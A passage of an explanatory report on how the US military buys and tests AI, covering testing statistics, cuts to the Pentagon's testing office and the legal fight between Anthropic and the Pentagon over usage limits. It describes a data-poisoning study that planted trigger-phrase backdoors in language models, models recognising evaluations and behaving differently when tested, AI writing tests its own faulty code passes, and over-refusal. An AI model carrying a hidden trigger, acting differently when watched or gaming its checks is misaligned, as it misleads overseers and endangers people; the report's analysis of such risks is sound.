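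Edwards also reports that a subcontractor, Seekr, will use AI agents to speed up both labeling and quality checks. This could improve the labels, since people get tired and bored, but that depends partly on whether the checks are independent. If the labeling and checking agents learned from the same images, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the labels are correct.

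Scale AI lost the competition and protested to the Government Accountability Office, which dismissed the case in late January 2026. Scale sued two days later, according to AI Directory.

It is still unclear whether price decided the award, but the structure of the contract may matter more. The agency orders labels as it needs them, so it can order fewer if they are bad. But because a single company holds the contract, the agency would need another contract to give the next batch to a rival. With two suppliers, it could occasionally send both the same thousand images and compare the labels. It would pay twice for those images, but it would learn something about the quality of all the others.

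### Expensive systems fail too

A high price doesn't prove that a company did the hidden work. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Toh and Gledhill (2025) report that four years after the Army hired Microsoft to build its troubled headset, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials still hadn't defined the minimum level of user acceptance. Without that minimum, nobody could have checked whether the headset met it.

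Weak competition also lets suppliers overcharge for simple things. According to Toh and Gledhill, Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser. If a buyer can be fooled about the price of a soap dispenser, a sole supplier's high price for AI is probably weak evidence of its quality.

Competition can expose weak suppliers because a rival knows where to look for faults and has a reason to point them out. Hart and colleagues add that competition protects quality best when users can judge it themselves. They expect it to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. Ukrainian drone pilots can judge their drones because they see which ones hit. An analyst using Maven is more like a hospital patient, because nothing on her screen shows her a truck that the software missed.

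Concern for its reputation can lead a company that wants to sell again to do better work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studied a large Italian utility that began scoring its suppliers' past work and using the scores to award new contracts. The average share of auditors' checks that suppliers passed rose from 25 percent to 90 percent.

In the worked example, skipping the checks saves $4 million and raises the chance of failure by 8 percentage points. If a failure would cost the company all its later sales, doing the checks is more profitable once the expected profit on those sales exceeds $50 million. Palantir, with an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion, may well have that much at stake, but a startup that isn't sure it will survive the year probably doesn't.

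The utility's suppliers also knew that auditors would inspect their work. A military failure may stay secret, or people may disagree about whose failure it was, as they did after the strike on the school in Minab. Small purchases may leave no record of how the supplier performed. As of 2021, the Pentagon required performance reports on services and information technology only for contracts above $1 million, according to Carril and colleagues.

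Officials often know more about suppliers than the records show. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* warns that taking away officials' freedom to choose suppliers can prevent productive long-term relationships. But that freedom also lets a dishonest official favor a friend. Carril and colleagues found that the value of this freedom depends on how complex the purchase is.

### When is the price to blame?

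The table returns to the two companies and shows who wins under three award rules, with the expected total cost in millions of dollars.

| Award rule | If the buyer can verify the checks | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, checks not required | Careless company, 21 | Careless company, 21 |
| Lowest price, checks required | Careful company, 17 | Careless company, 21 |
| Extra credit for checks | Careful company, 17 | Possibly the careless company, up to 25 |

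If the buyer can verify the checks, the award rule is to blame for a bad purchase. She could have required the checks or given credit for them, and either would have cut her expected cost by $4 million. If she can't verify them, changing the award rule doesn't solve the problem and may make it more expensive.

Military AI usually has some qualities that a buyer can measure and others that she can't easily see. She can test how many trucks the software finds on a clear day, so she has no excuse for ignoring the difference between 81 and 95 percent. It's harder to see how carefully someone labeled the ambulances or protected the training data. A suspiciously low bid is at least a warning about that work, and she can ask the company to justify it, as Turin's county engineers seem to have done. A company that says two people will label every image should be able to show her their hours in its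 budget.

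## How can a buyer tell whether a military AI system works?

A company's budget can show that it plans to pay two people to label every image, but once the software arrives, the buyer still has to find out how often it is wrong and under what conditions. The buyer can't leave this to the seller, who may have won the contract by skipping the checks.

### From the company's benchmark to daily use

Software that finds trucks in drone video would ideally go through four stages of testing.

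| Stage | Who runs it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor benchmark | The company | How many trucks the software finds in stored images | Whatever the company left out of the images |
| Developmental test | Engineers, before the design is final | Flaws such as failure in snow, while they are cheap to fix | How tired analysts will use the software |
| Operational test | Ordinary soldiers, with others playing the enemy | Whether a unit finds more trucks with it, even under jamming | Rare errors, and conditions that a test range can't reproduce |
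| Monitoring in use | The units that have it | New errors after an update or a change in enemy tactics | Errors nobody discovers, such as trucks it never marked |

A good result at one stage is weak evidence of how a system will perform at the next. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones American startups sent to Ukraine were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming. A realistic test with a jammer could have revealed the vulnerability to jamming before the startups shipped them.

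The Pentagon's independent testing office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), proposes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Engineers can fix a flaw much more cheaply if they find it early. The office's previous report also argued that AI is too complex to evaluate through dedicated operational tests alone, so evaluators need data from a system's whole life (DOT&E).

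Toh and Gledhill want to keep developmental and operational testing separate. Developmental tests help officials decide which programs to abandon before they have spent too much. A separate operational test makes the services set aside time to look for known weaknesses, such as documented forms of hacking, and for unexpected hazards. Toh and Gledhill also note that companies often reveal little about how they trained their AI.

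The two positions are partly compatible, because an independent evaluator can use the company's data without letting the company decide whether its product passed. Under a deadline, though, a combined test could become a company demonstration that soldiers merely attend.

Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. The Army did not do this for its augmented reality headset, and the inspector general warned that it could waste up to $21.88 billion as a result on a device soldiers might not want to use.

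### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Army wants to be 95 percent confident that its software makes fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting *n* decisions right in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*. That chance drops below 5 percent at 2,995 decisions, so the Army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives roughly the highest error rate that the test hasn't ruled out at that confidence level.

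The table applies this to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, treating each as one decision by the software. The last column gives the expected number of errors at the highest rate still possible, so the real number could be much lower.

| Trials without a failure | Highest error rate not ruled out | Errors in 13,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,200 |
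| 100 | About 3% | About 380 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 13 |
| 39,000 | About 0.008% | About 1 |

Even software that meets the standard could therefore make about 13 errors in a campaign of that size, and any of those errors could be mistaking a school for a military target.

If the software fails once, the Army needs about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same confidence. Even a program that errs once in 10,000 decisions, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. After a failure, an official with a deadline may be tempted to explain it away instead of paying for 1,700 more trials, and she will sometimes be right that the software is fine.

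Running 3,000 trials is practical for software that reads images. If an analyst needs ten minutes to establish what each picture shows, the job takes 500 hours, or about three weeks for four people. But 3,000 attacks with $1,000 drones would use $3 million worth of drones, and nobody will fire 3,000 Tomahawks to check their guidance. DOT&E's report says live tests can't cover every combat scenario and recommends simulation, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical tests. Nobody can use these methods to test advice on whether to start a war, because wars are too rare.

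The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Even a large test may include few rare objects. If one vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, a test on 3,000 vehicles includes only 30, and identifying all of them correctly wouldn't rule out an error rate of nearly 10 percent on ambulances.

An update weakens this evidence because the soldiers are no longer using the version that passed. If testers keep the old images, they can test the new version on them overnight. They also have good reason to withhold the images from the company, which could otherwise train its next version on them.

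A changed battlefield is harder to deal with. Suppose the software errs once in 1,000 decisions in familiar conditions but 30 percent of the time in a kind of dust storm it was never tested in. If 1 percent of decisions happen in such storms, the overall error rate rises to about 4 in 1,000, and the expected number of errors across 13,000 targets rises from 13 to 52.

No army seems to have published evidence that its analysts err less than once in 1,000 decisions, so a buyer who demands such evidence for software may reject a system that is better than her current analysts. But a flawed model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it.

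### Faults that a clean record can hide

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. An enemy will try to make sure that they don't.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A person would have noticed the Marines giggling under the box, but the software had only learned what walking people look like. More images of walking Marines would have raised the software's score without revealing this problem.

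The Pentagon can reduce this risk by paying people to try to fool the software before an enemy does. These testers won't find every way to fool it, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that methods for testing AI thoroughly are still emerging.

Tampered training data is harder to find. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared. The models otherwise worked normally. The largest model tested needed about as many planted documents as the smallest, although it had trained on over twenty times as much text.

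Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers didn't show that the same number would be enough to cause subtler harm. But suppose someone had trained targeting software to ignore any truck with a certain pattern painted on its roof. The software could pass 3,000 trials, or three million, if no truck in them had the pattern. The buyer would have a better chance of preventing this if she checked where the training data came from and who could change it, but she needs the company's cooperation to do that. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs, since many of these systems are proprietary.

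Language models pose a further problem for buyers because some can recognize a test and may behave more carefully during it than in actual use. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, the best models distinguished test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by a group of experts in February 2026, found that models' ability to recognize tests had become more common and made testing before release less reliable.

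This isn't a worry for software that only draws boxes around trucks, because it can't recognize a test. It matters more for agents that plan and use tools, since an exercise may contain obvious signs that it isn't real, such as an invented country. No public evidence shows a military model behaving worse in combat than in testing, but a test that the model recognizes couldn't reveal that difference. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by replaying records of real operations or mixing planted cases into the daily queue. A planted hospital would then test the model as well as whether the officer is paying attention.

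### What the Army found in its own prototype

Inspecting software can reveal faults even when it does everything its users ask. In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer wrote a memo about an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril led the work, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

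The memo called the prototype a "black box" and said the Army should treat it as very high risk, because an enemy might get in and stay undetected. Any authorized user could access every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the Army couldn't see what users were doing. One outside company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three other applications each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

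After the memo became public in October, Anduril said the memo described an outdated version of the system. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had already mitigated the critical problems, and presented the memo as part of its normal process for finding and fixing them. No independent test of the fixes seems to be public, so outsiders can't verify the Army's claim.

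The Army's defense is reasonable, since a prototype is the right place to find such flaws and its own official found them. But a successful exercise is weak evidence that a system is secure. Soldiers could have used the network for months without noticing the flaws, because a spy reading the Army's plans would not have slowed it down.

### The testing office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failing its tests. The services run most tests themselves, but DOT&E approves the test plans for the largest programs and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress, so that the people who want a weapon aren't the only ones judging it.

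On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Larger figures for the cut count only civilian positions. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 of these before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterward. But the office-by-office figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 before the order and show a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

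Congress gave the office's account $336 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 would cut that to $112 million, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). That includes money for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons damage targets and survive attack, and which would fall from $108 million to $11 million. For every $1,000 in the Pentagon's regular research and testing budget, the office would get 51 cents, down from $2.32.

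Hegseth argues that the office duplicated work and held up weapons that troops needed. He told Congress that the services, the combatant commands and others had complained that redundant decision-making caused years of unnecessary delay (Global Defence Technology). He estimated savings of more than $300 million a year, although the 2027 request would save about $224 million compared with 2026. He has also argued for accepting more risk when buying weapons so that troops face less in combat. This can be sensible, because soldiers keep using the old equipment while its replacement is tested. But if a fast purchase delivers software that fails, troops will again face more risk in combat, and they may not know it.

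An office that checks other people's work has to repeat some of it to catch their mistakes, though critics can plausibly complain about the duplication. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. However, as of May 2026 the office had not sent Congress an overdue report on the effects of the cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

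Unnamed sources gave Defense News another explanation, that leaders were annoyed by the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project, and feared the office would slow it down (Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025)). Hegseth said the concerns weren't specific to Golden Dome.

GAO's auditors spoke to the remaining staff, some of whom had more programs than before or programs in fields they didn't know. The office had gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. It lost access to its test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. It also dropped a directorate that covered emerging technologies, though it set up new teams for cyber and space.

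The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those dropped had finished testing, merged or been canceled. GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of faulty weapons reaching troops. It did not identify a case where this had happened, and its evidence came largely from employees with an interest in the office's size. However, a smaller office is also less likely to find faults that would show the cuts did harm.

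AI may also escape the office's attention because it can cost too little to require oversight. By law, the office must oversee programs that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. Cost is a reasonable guide to how much harm a bad ship could do, but a poor one for software, which can be cheap and still choose thousands of targets. The services can also use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs, and its staff worried that the services might use the route to avoid testing.

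By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its public annual reports from its website, including old ones. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The danger is real for new reports, but China has presumably already saved the old ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied in an August letter that the law requires an unclassified version whenever a report is restricted (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

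An earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, suggests that the Pentagon's testing rules needed work even without the cuts. It made 13 recommendations, including involving testers when officials first plan a purchase and testing with users in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one (GAO). Eight months later, it had carried out none of the 13, according to Warren and Norcross. DOT&E's own leadership also wants early testing with users, so a disagreement about principles is unlikely to explain the delay.

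### New rules that ask for more testing

The administration has added testing requirements elsewhere while cutting the office. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, calls for common methods of testing AI across national security agencies. The Navy could then rely on a test the Army had already run instead of repeating it, and a buyer could compare two companies' error rates, which she can't do if each company chose its own test images. But if every agency uses the same test, they will all miss the same faults, and companies will learn to build for that test.

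Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that rules in effect since September 8 treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". The code must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as code that people write, and a person must approve any change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers remain responsible for the result. They must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used, so that the Pentagon can find the affected software if a model turns out to have a hidden fault.

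The rules also apply to tests that AI writes, according to MeriTalk. This matters because an AI that misunderstands a requirement may write faulty code and then a test that the code passes.

Human approval has the same weakness here as in targeting. Suppose an AI writes 40,000 lines of safety-critical code in a day, and an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour. She would need 25 working days to check it all, so if her manager gives her two, she will approve most of it unread.

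The rules for software that uses AI require each part of the Pentagon to assess the risks of its particular use, confirm before deployment that the software performs well enough, and keep monitoring it afterward. Continued monitoring would detect the effects of a change in weather or enemy tactics better than a single test. But the organization that wants the software also decides what is good enough, an arrangement Congress created DOT&E to avoid.

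The Senate committee's draft defense bill would give that office the added duty of ensuring that AI-enabled weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", Arms Control Association reports. The draft would also create an incident repository, which would give testers real failures to learn from. Congress has already resisted the cuts once, providing about $18 million more for testing in 2026 than the White House had requested, according to Capaccio in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. A separate law now requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

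By the end of November, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget and was preparing another stopgap to replace the one that expires on December 11 (Defense Daily). Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's funding, so another one would protect the office's budget for a while, but it wouldn't bring back the experts who left.

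## Who sets the limits on use, the supplier or the government?

Because the Pentagon has fewer testers of its own, it has more reason to listen when a supplier warns that a product isn't ready. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its language model Claude wasn't safe for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it wanted contracts that ruled out both. The Pentagon answered that the government decides how to use what it buys. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in court since March 2026, and two courts have ruled in opposite directions.

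### The agreements of July 2025

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements in July 2025 to build prototypes for the Pentagon. According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained, the companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how well their models performed, and forecast the risks of their next models. The Pentagon could in turn give them test data, briefings on military missions and its plans for adopting AI.

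The papers also list "autonomous systems" as an area of work. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' close involvement casts some doubt on the limits they say they have placed on military use. She may be right, but the term "autonomous systems" is weak evidence of that, because it covers resupply boats as well as armed drones.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

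American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

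On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which implies that Claude is a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act, which implies that Claude is essential, to force the company to provide it without limits on use.

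Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, though Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The campaign against Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

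### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's contract for classified networks is dated February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI also agreed to put their models on classified networks.

Under the OpenAI contract, the company's engineers will work inside the military to help staff set up and use OpenAI's models. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. An engineer at a headquarters may learn much more about how officers use a model than anyone at the company's offices could. But she may find it awkward to object to what she sees, since her job is to make the system useful to the people around her.

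The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the document. Outsiders can't tell whether the section lets OpenAI check on the Pentagon or only describes how the Pentagon will check on the software. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but that is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

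Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. Even a draft suggests that someone wanted fewer refusals, though there can be legitimate reasons for that. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A bomb disposal team would similarly need a model that is willing to discuss explosives.

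### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The California case concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She struck down Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

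The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", read alongside "sabotage", should cover only deceptive or subversive acts.

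The different wording explains why the courts disagreed about the definition, but not why they disagreed about retaliation, since they were considering much the same events. Judge Lin relied on the timing of the penalties and on Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any reprisal, and concluded that the contract dispute was the real cause. The strongest evidence for Judge Lin's view is probably Michael's memo recommending the designation, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

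The D.C. Circuit's reading is very broad. National Law Review warns that it could cover an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

As of early December, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it cannot enforce the wider ban. The difference could be small in practice, because it is unclear whether accounting software that runs on Claude counts as part of a contractor's Pentagon work, and National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

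Both rulings could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court does not seem to have decided by early December. The government's appeal in the California case was also open as of October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

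The lawsuits are about what the government may do to a company that says no, besides choosing another supplier. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers. Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Whether it could have done so depends on the kind of limit.

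| Limit | How it works | Could Anthropic use it to stop an operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | No, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude |
| Trained refusal | The model declines certain requests | Not on demand, though Claude might refuse at a bad moment |
| Remote control | The company can change the model or switch it off | No, because it has no access to models it has delivered |

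The third kind would be the most dangerous in a war. Michael raised it in his memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer the government had backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection is that it distrusts the company.

Trained refusals are a more serious worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing necessary work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before using it, so they would probably notice if it refused common requests, but they could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.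 No evidence suggests that Anthropic planned such a change, and a hidden fault could come from any supplier.

Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Offering exceptions by phone is more flexible than offering none, but to a ship's crew with a missile on the way, having to call the company first would feel like a veto.

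### The case for government control

Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can cut off the money, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If he is allowed to forbid autonomous weapons because he thinks they are unsafe, another chief executive could forbid arms for an ally because he dislikes its government. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

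Supplier limits also pose a practical problem, because a headquarters that uses models from four companies might have to follow four lists of banned uses, and an officer under pressure would have to remember which list applied. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes a brief the group filed in support of the Pentagon. In it, the group argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology, or to set conditions on its use, creates a risk even if the vendor means no harm.

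The Pentagon's own experience supports this. On March 5, it gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work. A seven-month switch would be too slow to help in a 39-day war.

### The case for the supplier's limits

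Anthropic's main argument, which Amodei made in a January email, was that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company that has tested a model for months will know of weaknesses that a buyer has not found, especially when the buyer has just halved its central testing office.

But knowing about a weakness is a reason to disclose it, and the buyer can still decide for itself after a warning. A drug company tells doctors what its drug does to the liver, and they sometimes prescribe it anyway. The supplier's knowledge is also incomplete. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it didn't know the conditions in which soldiers would encounter the faults it knew about. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that AI companies have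 a conflict of interest when they judge the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessments.

The argument about the law seems stronger. "All lawful uses" protects people only if the law already forbids the uses that would harm them. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Suppose an agency may lawfully read what anyone posts in public, and an analyst needs ten minutes to write a profile of one person. Profiling ten million people would take more than 800 analysts a full year, so no agency does it, and Congress has had little reason to forbid it. A language model could make such profiling practical before Congress has debated it.

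No American law requires weapons to have a person in the loop, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" is therefore agreeing to autonomous weapons, on terms that the Pentagon largely sets.

None of this shows that a company should fill the gap. Anthropic's ban was also hard to enforce, because it relied on a promise from the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept it. The ban may have been useful mainly because it made the Pentagon ask openly for something it could otherwise have done quietly.

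### The terms in NSPM-11

Trump's June 5 memorandum, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position policy for all the national security agencies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes three terms that affect suppliers.

Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it. This is mostly sensible, because an army shouldn't rely on software that someone else can switch off. The clauses will presumably let a company make changes that the government has approved, because otherwise nobody could install updates. Whether a trained refusal counts as preventing use is a harder question. If it does, a supplier might have to remove refusals that protect the user, such as declining to invent a source.

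Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording leaves open whether a company that publicly argues for limits but still signs the contract has begun such a pattern.

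Finally, agencies are to adapt AI from many suppliers. This is the best answer to the fear that a supplier will veto a use, since a refusal matters much less if a rival's model is already running on the same network. It also weakens the case for the second term, because once the Pentagon can replace a reluctant supplier in a day, it has little need to punish one, and each company it expels leaves it with fewer replacements.

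NSPM-11 does bar agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Anthropic was worried about surveillance that is lawful.

### Do companies now compete on permissive terms?

When Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, he was using the prospect of a more permissive supplier as leverage. OpenAI signed three days later. AI companies had already been loosening their restrictions for some time. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work the next year, according to The Intercept. Even Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions before Hegseth threatened it.

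OpenAI's stated terms don't fit this theory well. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, that is one more ban than Anthropic wanted. If the Pentagon simply chose the most permissive supplier, it should have rejected OpenAI as well.

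The two companies' bans may differ in substance. The word "direct" is narrow, so OpenAI's model might be allowed to choose a truck as a target as long as other software steers the drone. The contract may also let the Pentagon decide what counts as a violation. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but OpenAI was a rival and had just taken his customer. The blacked-out oversight section might settle the question.

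The comparison with price also fails in one respect, because the law limits how much use a company can offer to permit. "Any lawful use" works like the minimum requirement in a lowest-price technically acceptable (LPTA) competition, where a company gains nothing by exceeding it, since a company can't win by offering to break the law. Companies could still compete on how seldom their models refuse.

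The quality of a supplier's model matters as well. In the spring, while the designation was in force, government agencies were already working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and still went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael still called the company a supply chain risk on television the next day. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, although Judge Lin had found that only the two bans were in dispute. He may have been describing the terms for ordinary customers.

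Employees press AI companies to keep their limits. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts, and a company that drops its limits may lose some engineers.

The designation differed from competitive pressure because it could work even if no rival offered better terms. A company that loses on price loses one contract, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. To use invented numbers, suppose a military contract would bring a company $10 million in profit, but dropping its limits on use would cost it $15 million as staff and customers left. The company would refuse the contract. If refusing also put $30 million of other business at risk, it would sign.

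Congress may remove this second kind of pressure. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a draft of next year's defense bill that would forbid the government from labeling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If it becomes law, the company in the example could refuse again without being labeled a risk, and the Pentagon would give the contract to someone else.
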